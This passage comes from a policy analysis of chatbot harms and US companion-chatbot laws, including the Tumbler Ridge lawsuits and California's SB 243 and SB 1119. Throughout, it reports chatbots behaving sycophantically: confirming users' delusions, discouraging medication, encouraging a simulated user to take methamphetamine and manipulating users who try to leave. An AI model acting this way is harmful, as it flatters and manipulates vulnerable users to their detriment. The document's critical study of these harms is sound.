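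The families also blame the model. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a complaint alleging that GPT-4o "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Eric Goldman, a law professor, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and he rejected treating chatbots as defective products.

The evidence for these two failures is very different. OpenAI has said it would refer the same account to the police today, and Altman has apologised that it did not do so at the time. Its detection system worked the first time, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome in June. The failure was in the referral threshold or how staff applied it, and later in the check for repeat offenders.

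Little is publicly known about the model's part. Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce certain documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The logs could show whether ChatGPT encouraged the attacker, refused, or did both at different times. They would also need to show which model replied, because GPT-5 became the default in August 2025 and some of the conversations on the second account may not have involved GPT-4o.

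It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented the attack eight months later, since that depends on what the police could lawfully have done and what they already knew. OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada, partly because the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who may have evidence are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

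Most of the changes in O'Leary's letter address the escalation failure. OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that staff could refer a user who had not named a target, a method and a time. It promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It also promised to direct users to local helplines, which may help others but has no clear connection to what went wrong in this case.

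O'Leary wrote that experts had helped OpenAI refine the criteria "several months ago", so this work apparently began before the attack. She did not say whether staff had reviewed accounts banned under the old criteria. If they had not, the refined criteria could not help with anyone the company had already assessed.

There is no public evidence yet that the new criteria work better. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. A similar count of referrals over threatened violence, with the share that police considered serious, would help show whether the criteria identify dangerous people or mostly lead to police visiting the homes of harmless ones.

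### Do headlines favour quick restrictions?

A company under public pressure might choose a restriction it can announce immediately over a repair that takes months. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), the largest relevant study, covers 9,705 entries from three databases of incidents involving AI of every kind, with one news article for each entry. A language model listed the responses in each article, then gave the entry up to five labels from a taxonomy of 32 types. It found and classified responses in 6,893 entries.

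Depending on the database, 20% to 25% of these entries included restrictions on a system or its use, 30% to 43% included investigations, and 34% to 45% included legal or regulatory action. Only 3% to 4% included explicit denial or avoidance by the company, but news articles seldom report a company's silence, so the true share is probably higher.

These numbers don't support the idea that companies usually respond with restrictions, but they can't rule out that publicity favours restriction. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that retraining and other engineering work mostly happens out of public view, while lawsuits and orders are easy to report. A low count of repairs could mean either that companies made few repairs or that reporters never heard about them.

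Relying on a single article adds another bias towards fast responses. For example, one entry records that Character.AI responded to a suit over a teenager's death by announcing that it had hired safety staff. This was probably the Garcia suit. If so, an article from that time could not have reported that the company ended open-ended chat for teenagers a year later.

The labels are also rough. The study gives two OpenAI changes as an example of a "restriction": reminders to take breaks, which are a quick addition to the product, and a change to how ChatGPT answers personal questions, which may have required retraining. The model assigned the labels from their names alone, without definitions. In a check of 375 extracted statements, 87% were faithful to the article, and most of the others had dropped its hedging or attribution. The taxonomy also counts announced plans as responses, whether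 or not the company carried them out.

OpenAI's record only partly supports the idea. Parental controls and routing came soon after the Raine suit, but so did the retrained model, which OpenAI released less than six weeks after the suit. OpenAI didn't release a fix for danger that builds up over separate chats until May 2026, almost nine months after it had admitted that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. The delay may reflect the difficulty of the fix more than a lack of headlines, since the lawsuits and the coverage continued throughout.

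### Internal data or public pressure

OpenAI argues that it finds problems in its own data and works on them whether or not the press covers them. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, before the Raines sued, it said it was developing better tests for mental and emotional distress. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, without a lawsuit. It can also measure problems that reporters can't, such as signs of psychosis or mania in about one message in 10,000.

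Critics reply that OpenAI acts when outsiders force it to. The letter to the Canadian government came two days after ministers met OpenAI, and O'Leary acknowledged that the ministers had requested the direct police contacts. On 28 April 2026, the day before the seven families sued, OpenAI published its long explanation of how it handles threats of violence. The Government of British Columbia (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had "made no meaningful efforts to address the harm" to those affected. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them, and he wants a legal duty to report threats.

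The dates alone don't show whether outside pressure caused a change, because a company may speed up or announce work it had already started. Earlier work and outside pressure can also both contribute to the same change. The October 2025 retraining grew out of earlier work, but the suit may have led OpenAI to release it sooner or to publish the results.

Having internal data also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, and Allan Brooks had sent the company excerpts from his own delusional chats. OpenAI did not need journalists to alert it in either case, though better reporting might have increased the pressure to act.

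Regulators also sometimes rely on the companies' own descriptions. In a letter to AI developers, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 state attorneys general warned of chatbots "validating user’s doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive action". Their wording closely matches OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update. Unlike OpenAI, the attorneys general called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine users' choices.

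OpenAI has also tried to shape the rules it will have to follow. In early 2026 it joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety and civil society groups objected to both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. The sponsors paused the campaign, but two bills in the legislature then built on their proposal.

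## Do the legal requirements match the ways harm occurs?

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Most of these laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is not human, refer suicidal users to help and give children extra protection. Some of these requirements fit much better than others with the evidence on how harm occurs.

### The law in December 2026

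*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three laws already in force, in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine that take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve require a crisis protocol and disclosure that the chatbot is not human. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties for users under 18, such as blocking sexual content, avoiding emotional manipulation and giving parents controls. Other counts of chatbot laws differ because their definitions differ. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists New Hampshire, Utah and Maine among the states that passed such laws in 2025, but none of these is among the twelve.

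California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, dates from October 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). In 2026 legislators worked on two bills to extend it, AB 2023 and SB 1119. AB 2023 was moved to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Buffy Wicks, who led AB 2023, had become a co-author of SB 1119, so the legislators seem to have combined their efforts rather than rejected AB 2023. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September, and it is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

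Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The same law deletes SB 243's duties towards users a company knows are minors. It sets no later date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so for the first half of 2027 companies will apparently have no duty under either law to remind minors to take breaks or to take measures against showing them sexually explicit images. The crisis protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

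New York also tightened its rules on companion chatbots. Its first law, which took effect in November 2025, mainly covered disclosure and crisis response. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features for minors from 1 January 2027. A company that breaks it could have to pay damages, destroy data or shut down the chatbot, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

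Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable law. The House approved a package of child-safety bills in late June 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators have also introduced separate chatbot bills, including one that would set out a federal framework for children's safety and privacy (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026) and another that would ban romantic exchanges with minors (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Bills not passed before this Congress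 ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

A broader federal law could also remove duties that states have already imposed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws.

The European Union has no separate companion-chatbot law, but two parts of its AI Act cover similar issues. One requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The other bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, whether or not the distortion was intended.

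### How the requirements compare

The ratings below compare each requirement with the evidence on how harm occurs. A "matched" requirement addresses a fault known to occur, while a "partly matched" one leaves out an important part of that fault. A "mismatched" requirement addresses something else, and "untested" means there is too little evidence to judge. Most of the laws haven't taken effect yet, and no published study appears to have measured whether any of them has reduced deaths, delusions or violence.

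| Requirement | Where it applies | What it assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human disclosure | All twelve states | Users mistake the chatbot for a person | Mismatched in most known cases |
| Break reminders | California until the end of 2026, and some other states and bills | A reminder will end a harmful session | Untested |
| Time limits | California, for minors, from July 2027 | Long use is dangerous | Partly matched |
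| Crisis referral | All twelve states | The user lacks information about where to find help | Partly matched |
| Further intervention in a continuing crisis | Oregon, with related duties in Colorado and Georgia | One referral may not be enough | Matched |
| Protections for minors only | Most of the twelve states | Children face the main risk | Partly matched |
| Definition based on what a chatbot can do | California | People may use any chatbot for company | Matched |
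| Definition based on design or marketing | A federal proposal | Only products sold as companions are dangerous | Mismatched |
| Ban on excessive flattery | California, for minors | Sycophancy takes the form of praise | Partly matched |
| Bans on engagement techniques | Several states, mostly for minors | Companies try to prolong use | Partly matched |
| Memory off by default | California, for minors | Memory deepens attachment or delusion | Untested |
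| Risk assessments and audits | California | No particular mechanism | Untested |

### Non-human disclosure

The most common requirement is to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, but few of the people in the known cases seem to have thought they were talking to a person. Jacob Irwin, for example, presumably knew that ChatGPT was a machine and trusted its judgement anyway. Disclosure also doesn't contradict the belief that a chatbot is a conscious or divine machine.

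California's general duty requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. Few adults who open ChatGPT could claim to have been misled, so OpenAI may never owe them a notice.

Other laws and bills require repeated reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Future of Privacy Forum describes a Pennsylvania bill with reminders every three hours and a South Carolina bill with reminders as often as every half-hour. In an opinion paper that reports no new experiment, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that such reminders may fail, or even do harm, when users already know this. The harm is plausible for a lonely person who has no one else to confide in, but nobody appears to have measured it.

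The closest test of disclosure is an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who found that labelling a reply as AI did not weaken the influence of its flattery. This is evidence against relying on disclosure to counter sycophancy, but the participants were ordinary adults who saw one label and one reply about an everyday dispute. A useful trial would randomly assign heavy users to see frequent, occasional or no reminders that they are talking to an AI, then track their beliefs, loneliness and chatbot use for several weeks.

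Disclosure is useful when a persona claims to be a real person, or when a young child is confused about what is replying. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington goes further than other states by requiring companies to stop chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human. Under that rule, a chatbot could still say that it is an AI and that it is in love with the user. Claims of feelings or sentience are common in the chat logs of people who reported harm. California's new law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion.

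Recurring mandatory notices also raise questions about compelled speech under the First Amendment, which protects free expression in the United States, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A state that has to defend the notices in court would benefit from better evidence that they work.

### Break reminders and time limits

When a company knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026)). A user can dismiss the reminder and carry on, and someone in a manic episode may feel no need to stop. ChatGPT has shown break reminders since 2025, but OpenAI has published no figures on how many people take the break. Reminders may help someone who has simply lost track of time, but there is no good evidence either way.

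SB 1119 replaces the three-hour rule with stronger limits. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. As of March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no bill that would set session limits or automatically end risky conversations, so California's limits depart from earlier proposals.

The legal requirements don't exactly match how safeguards degrade in long conversations. Safeguards weaken as the amount of text in a conversation grows, but the requirements are based on minutes. The final text does not require the company to start a new conversation after an hour, and it allows users aged 16 and 17 to return to a stored conversation. At one exchange a minute for two hours a day, a teenager could add 840 exchanges to the same conversation in a week. A rule aimed at degradation would require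 the company either to show that its safeguards still work after that many exchanges or to start a new conversation.

The daily limit may still help by leaving more time for sleep and other people. But a child could use the two hours in the middle of the night, and the limit covers only one company's chatbots, so the child can then switch to another's. ChatGPT's version for teenagers has a feature called Quiet Hours (OpenAI, 2026), which may protect sleep better than a daily limit if it blocks use at night.

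### Crisis protocols

All twelve states require companies to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. This duty applies to adults as well as children and addresses a well-documented problem, chatbots missing signs that a user is in crisis. Some states extend it to severe emotional crises, violence or eating disorders. Hawaii also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, one of the few references to clinical standards in any of the laws.

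A chatbot can satisfy a law that requires only a referral by suggesting a hotline, and still give a harmful answer many messages later. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help, so it would have met such a requirement even though the conversations continued.

California's wording is a little broader than that. A company must maintain a protocol "for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and the referral is one part of it. But a company could meet its duty to maintain the protocol and publish its details even if the protocol often failed. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A high count could mean that a chatbot is good at recognising danger, that many of its users are in danger, or that it repeatedly refers the same user without helping them. The reports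 would be more useful if they also covered a sample of what the chatbot wrote after each referral.

Oregon's law best matches the ways harm occurs. It requires "additional intervention" for a user who still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, and companies must use clinical best practices to choose that intervention. Colorado and Georgia likewise require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. These rules address unheeded warnings without prescribing a specific response. A company could have the chatbot drop its persona, refuse to discuss suicide methods, or connect the user to a person. But the duty depends on detection, so it would not help someone who never expresses distress explicitly. It may also fail if the product doesn't carry warning signs over from earlier chats.

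Another California proposal went further. It would have stopped the chatbot from replying after a "credible crisis expression" until a human moderator had reviewed it, according to the California State Assembly. This would guarantee that a person saw the conversation, but it could leave a suicidal user waiting without a reply. The number of reviews could also be hard to manage. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that people in the United States sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 12 million conversations in 2025. If California's share of those conversations matches its share of the population, that is about 27,000 a week in the state, not counting false alarms.

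SB 1119 has a milder version for children. If a company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. A direct connection is better than a printed number because a person in crisis may not take the extra step of contacting the line.

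Press accounts have simplified this rule. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) writes that the operator "will be required to alert parents" if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the final text, a company may choose the crisis line instead of alerting parents. It must notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla had described the bill in much the same way as Lecher, so the reporter may have relied on the legislators' own summary. A parent who read either account could wrongly expect to be warned of a threat.

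None of the common duties that Tobey and colleagues describe requires a company to tell the police about a threat of violence. A state that extends its crisis protocol to violence therefore improves detection, which already worked in the Tumbler Ridge case. To address the failure to warn in that case, the state would need a rule on when a company must warn someone.

### Limits for minors

The strongest provisions protect only children. Under SB 1119, these include the time limits and the bans on romance, flattery and claims of sentience. Adults in California get the general crisis protocol, and they get the notice if they would otherwise be misled.

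Yet most of the people in the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied were adults. A law limited to minors would not have protected Irwin, who was 30, even if it described the fault well.

There are good reasons to begin with children. They have less experience judging advice, parents can supervise them, and the law has long accepted restrictions on children that it would not accept on adults. An adult may reasonably object if the state decides how long a private conversation can last. But a rule against encouraging self-harm or confirming delusions barely restricts an adult's freedom, and a chatbot that does either is at fault whatever the user's age. Rules about the chatbot's conduct could therefore apply to everyone, even if rules that restrict the user's freedom apply only to minors.

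Protections for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. California relies on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, so a child who uses a parent's device may appear to be an adult. A company that doesn't want to determine ages must apply most of the children's protections to all its users. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), New York similarly bans the unsafe features for any user whose age the company has not checked, so a company can't avoid the law by not asking. Companies there must offer more than one way of proving age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

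In a report from the think tank ITIF, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy ineffective social media remedies such as age verification and blanket bans. This criticism fits some provisions, like limits on notifications and screen time, which were designed for feeds and don't change what a chatbot writes. It fits SB 1119 as a whole less well, because the bill's bans on flattery and claims of sentience make sense only for a system that converses with users. Ambrose favours transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents, but tools for parents would not help the adults either.

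### Which chatbots count as companions

Even a well-designed duty has no effect on a product the law doesn't cover. The Future of Privacy Forum describes three ways of defining a companion chatbot. California's definition covers systems capable of meeting social needs. New York's first law defines them by their behavior, for example retaining information about users or starting emotional conversations. The GUARD Act, a federal proposal, covers products that a company designed or marketed to simulate companionship.

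A definition based on marketing could miss ChatGPT, the product in most of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied. A capability test probably covers ChatGPT, but it may also cover tutoring tools and wellness apps that nobody uses as a friend. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the proposal for human moderators partly because it found California's definition too broad.

Some states do not use companionship to define which chatbots their laws cover. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Chatbot laws* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation. Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut to this group. Both accounts are by practising lawyers, so their disagreement suggests that a company with a chatbot in Connecticut may not find it obvious whether this definition applies there.

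New York's second law is also broad, although press reports describe it as a law on "companion" chatbots. Its definition of a "covered AI companion" covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", according to Bot Mutiny. The law exempts customer-service and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics. This condition avoids a gap in laws that exempt a chatbot "used for customer service" without specifying what happens when a customer starts talking about suicide.

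McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have sought to narrow such definitions with wording that would exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, a law could correctly describe how harm occurs but not cover the system in which it occurs.

### Flattery and engagement

AB 2023 would have regulated sycophancy by name. It defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires for the primary purpose of optimising engagement, and SB 1119 had a similar definition as late as July, according to analyses by the California State Assembly. The definition rightly describes agreement rather than praise, but its purpose requirement doesn't match how sycophancy can arise, because training on human feedback can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. Even with a model as plainly sycophantic as OpenAI's April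 2025 update, a prosecutor would have had to prove that its replies served mainly to hold people's attention.

The final text of SB 1119 removes the word and the test of purpose. A company must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. Anyone with a transcript can look for such praise, and it doesn't matter why the model produced it.

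But the new wording describes the behaviour more narrowly. ChatGPT's assurance to Irwin that he was not unwell contained no praise. A model can also use a flat tone to endorse a user's actions or beliefs. A company could remove the compliments from its chatbot's replies and leave most of this behaviour in place. Another part of the law may fill some of the gap by requiring companies to prevent most chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child. A better test of sycophancy would give the model the same false claim with and without signs that the user believes it, and check whether its answer changes.

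Rules on engagement have a similar problem with intent. New York's second law bans outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A transcript can show that a reply was unsafe, and perhaps that the user kept typing, but not that the system was optimised for that result. The wording may also favour a company with weak guardrails, because an engaging reply has less to override.

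Provisions that describe what a chatbot does are easier to apply. SB 1119 covers a chatbot that discourages a child from taking breaks or suggests that the child needs to return often. This matches research that found some companion apps gave manipulative replies when users tried to leave. New York bans outputs that encourage a minor to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help. Such a reply could do harm whatever the company intended, and a court could find it in the chat log.

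None of these rules directly governs how companies train and release models. If a company's attention to usage figures encourages sycophancy, banning particular sentences restricts what the chatbot says without addressing that cause.

Several states' rules against posing as a therapist or other professional also address only part of the problem. They would stop a persona from claiming a licence. But ChatGPT discouraged Shah and Morrin's patient from taking an antipsychotic, and nothing in their account suggests that it claimed to be a doctor.

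### Memory

From July 2027, California will require companies to switch off a companion chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for children under 16, unless a parent turns it on. For users aged 16 and 17, memory may be on by default only if the company has effective guardrails that keep its safety measures from degrading. Examples in the law include limits on long exchanges and controls that stop memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on risky topics.

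There is little evidence that saved memory contributes to serious harm. In its letter supporting the bill, OpenAI argued that memory makes ChatGPT safer for teenagers by helping it apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. The company has an interest in keeping the feature, but its argument is sound when the saved notes record earlier signs of danger.

The law allows for this by excluding information necessary for the child's safety from its definition of persistent memory, so a company can apparently keep safety notes while switching off the rest. This is more precise than a general ban would have been. Of these provisions, the guardrail for older teenagers comes closest to naming long-conversation degradation. Oddly, the law applies that guardrail only to memory across chats, although OpenAI admitted the fault in single long conversations.

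### Risk assessments and audits

A legislature can also require companies to reduce harm without specifying how the harm occurs. Under SB 1119, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take measures that reasonably reduce them. The assessment must cover physical and severe psychological harm, among other categories. It can therefore include dangers that the rest of the law barely mentions, such as bad medical advice in a neutral tone, and dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

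This flexibility means a company can miss problems it doesn't test for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update. The law makes such omissions a little harder by requiring a company to describe its methods, cite the research it consulted and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. But the company still selects the tests, and it may be unclear whether a modest update or a rewritten system prompt counts as a substantial modification. An earlier version included a general duty not to pose an unreasonable risk to minors (CalMatters, 2026), which would have put more weight on outcomes than on documentation.

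Independent audits could catch a weak assessment, but the first audits of existing products are not due until 1 January 2029, with later ones every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably includes the makers of most specialised companion apps. The auditor reports on whether the company follows the law and on how it tested its safeguards. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the attorney general needs a reason to ask for the full report.

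Readers can also easily misunderstand these duties. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page describes annual risk assessments and a yearly public report by the attorney general. Both were in earlier versions of the bill but are not in the final text printed below the summary.

Colorado may give companies a clearer idea of what counts as adequate. In August its attorney general proposed rules under which the state would consider whether safeguards were available and effective, and whether a company had tested, monitored and corrected its product. This suits a technology that changes every few months, because a company couldn't keep relying on a safeguard that had stopped working. Connecticut's stricter law forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since training can't cover every situation,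 a strict reading could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

SB 1119 also requires a company to keep the relevant records of a child's conversations for at least three years if it has alerted a parent to a threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that the child has died or been seriously hurt because of the conversations. Families and investigators will then be able to read what was said. But the text mentions only a record of the conversation, so a company might keep every message and still discard the hidden instructions, the classifier's scores and the record of which model version was used.

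## Did inaccurate reporting cause the mismatches?

California's legislative record contains many technical errors, but none of them clearly changed what a law requires. Committee staff, advocates and lobbyists introduced several of the errors themselves. Free-speech law, older statutes and objections from technology companies explain more of the mismatched provisions than inaccurate reporting does.

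To show that a news report caused a mismatch, a critic would need evidence that the report contained an error and that legislators relied on it, and a reason to think legislators would have written the provision differently if the report had been right. The last of these is the hardest to establish, but early drafts help, because a provision that appeared before an article can't have come from it.

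California is a good place to look because it publishes every version of a bill and its committee staff write footnoted analyses, so outsiders can see much of what legislators had in front of them. California also influences other states. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in April 2026, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that other states were replicating SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law.

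### Attention and content

News coverage can persuade legislators to deal with a problem without determining what they do about it. Political scientists call this influence on attention "agenda-setting". In the classic 1972 paper, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important closely matched those the news had emphasised. Their result supports only the claim about attention, because they studied voters' priorities, not the wording of laws.

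In California, the press clearly drew attention to chatbots. In *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, said the dangers had become apparent as "stories of disastrous outcomes mount in the media". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) also links that year's bills to growing public scrutiny.

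But the bill became weaker just as the coverage intensified. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about their son's death. On 4 September, the Assembly removed or narrowed several of the bill's main duties. It then passed the bill by 59 votes to 1. The Senate, which had passed the stricter version by 28 to 5 in June, agreed to the weaker one by 33 to 3. The coverage may have won votes, but the weaker text may have done so too.

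### How SB 243 changed

Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces every version of the bill. The first version covered only "user-created" characters that seem to have a personality, a definition that fits Character.AI well but would have excluded ChatGPT. It required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. It also required audits, annual reports and notices that the chatbot was not human, but it did not require a crisis protocol.

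The reports would have included how many minors attempted or died by suicide after a company detected suicidal thoughts. On 24 March, Padilla dropped those counts, perhaps because a company seldom learns what happens to a user, and added a crisis protocol to the bill. Four days later he extended the ban on rewards to cover adults and required a notice at the start of each interaction and every three hours. He also replaced the bill's definition with one that covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs, which brought ChatGPT within the bill five months before the Raine suit.

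Padilla later made two changes that committee staff had suggested in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April. The changes required auditors to be independent and sent the reports to a different agency.

The amendments of 4 September went much further. The table shows who had already argued for a change, but it doesn't prove that their arguments led to it.

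| Subject | Before 4 September | Final text | Who had argued for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Removed | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Non-human disclosure | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For users who would otherwise be misled, and for known minors | TechNet's coalition |
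| Audits | Regular, by an independent auditor | Removed | TechNet's coalition |
| Annual reports | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and what its protocols are; from July 2027 | TechNet's coalition; committee staff |
| Exempt products | Customer-service bots | Also business tools, some video game characters and smart speakers | TechNet's coalition, which called the definition too broad |
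| Crisis protocol | Respond to suicidal thoughts that users express | Also prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content | Unclear; the Electronic Frontier Foundation had called the old duty vague |
| Sexual content | No rule | Limits for known minors | Unclear |

The best evidence of the industry's influence comes from comparing two editions of a floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). In the edition from before the September amendments, a letter from TechNet, a technology trade group, includes a section objecting to the notices, reports and audits. The later edition drops that section but keeps the letter's complaints about the definition and private lawsuits. The amendments had apparently resolved the objections that were dropped.

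The industry did not get everything it wanted. The bill still covered general-purpose assistants and still let injured users sue. The crisis protocol arguably became stronger, because it now covered what the chatbot wrote as well as what the user wrote.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators in *SB 243* (2025) that the amendments "significantly narrow the requirements imposed by the bill". Several supporters stopped supporting the bill. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, wrote in its withdrawal letter that the amendments had reduced the bill to "little more than value signaling". KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reports that California's paediatricians also withdrew their support.

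The history of the non-human disclosure duty is strong evidence that the press did not cause this mismatch. In July, TechNet argued that people were less likely to mistake a general-purpose assistant for a human. Staff replied in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that the bill "is not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human", but about protecting people who form intense relationships with chatbots. Two months later, the Assembly limited the notice for adults to those who would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Legislators therefore aimed the duty at a problem that staff had already told them was not the bill's main concern.

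### Errors that began in the legislature

Two Assembly committees analysed the same text of SB 243 a week apart, and the second analysis was less accurate. On 8 July, the Privacy Committee's staff correctly described an experiment in which researchers gave a chatbot a scenario about "Pedro", a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, and the chatbot encouraged him to take some. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) instead described the experiment as a "documented case" in which a chatbot encouraged "a user" to relapse.

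The Judiciary Committee's staff cited their colleagues' analysis and probably worked from it. They treated another test as a real call. In that mock call, the magazine WIRED got a customer-service bot to agree to hide that it was an AI. The staff also joined two of the Character.AI chatbot's replies to Setzer into one quotation. They wrote that a chatbot "persuaded" a Belgian man to sacrifice himself, but the article they cite quotes his widow as saying that he proposed the idea and the chatbot then encouraged him.

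The two committees also explained sycophancy differently. The Privacy Committee traced it to training that favours pleasing short-term interactions, which is roughly right. The Judiciary Committee described a tendency to affirm users "to prolong interaction", which wrongly presents a side effect of training as intentional.

Even errors in a news citation spread between analyses. The Privacy Committee misspelled an NPR reporter's name and dated the story to December 2025, five months after the hearing. The Judiciary Committee's analysis and both floor analyses repeat both mistakes, although the Senate's staff had cited the story correctly in April.

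None of these errors seems to have affected the law. They made chatbots sound more dangerous, but the bill came out of the Judiciary Committee unchanged, and the next amendments mostly weakened it.

The Brussels Times originally named ChatGPT in its headline about the Belgian man, who had used a different product, but this error didn't reach the record. The California analyses call the chatbot Eliza and cite the headline as "Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with chatbot", which suggests that the newspaper had corrected it.

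The final Senate analysis had a different problem, because staff reprinted letters about earlier drafts. It quotes psychiatrists praising a duty to report suicidal thoughts among minors and the EFF attacking the limits on rewards, but the bill no longer contained either provision. A senator who read only those letters before voting would have misunderstood what the bill did.

### The retelling of Setzer's last conversations

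The most plausible case of an error affecting a provision is a simplified account of what the chatbot wrote to Setzer. According to an analysis reproduced by CalMatters, Common Sense Media and the National AI Youth Council told the Senate Health Committee that when Setzer expressed some struggles, the chatbot failed to recognise that he needed help and told him to "come home". Padilla's press release gives much the same account.

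But when Setzer mentioned suicide in an earlier exchange, the chatbot told him not to talk like that. It stayed in character and, in the published excerpt, did not refer him to anyone for help.

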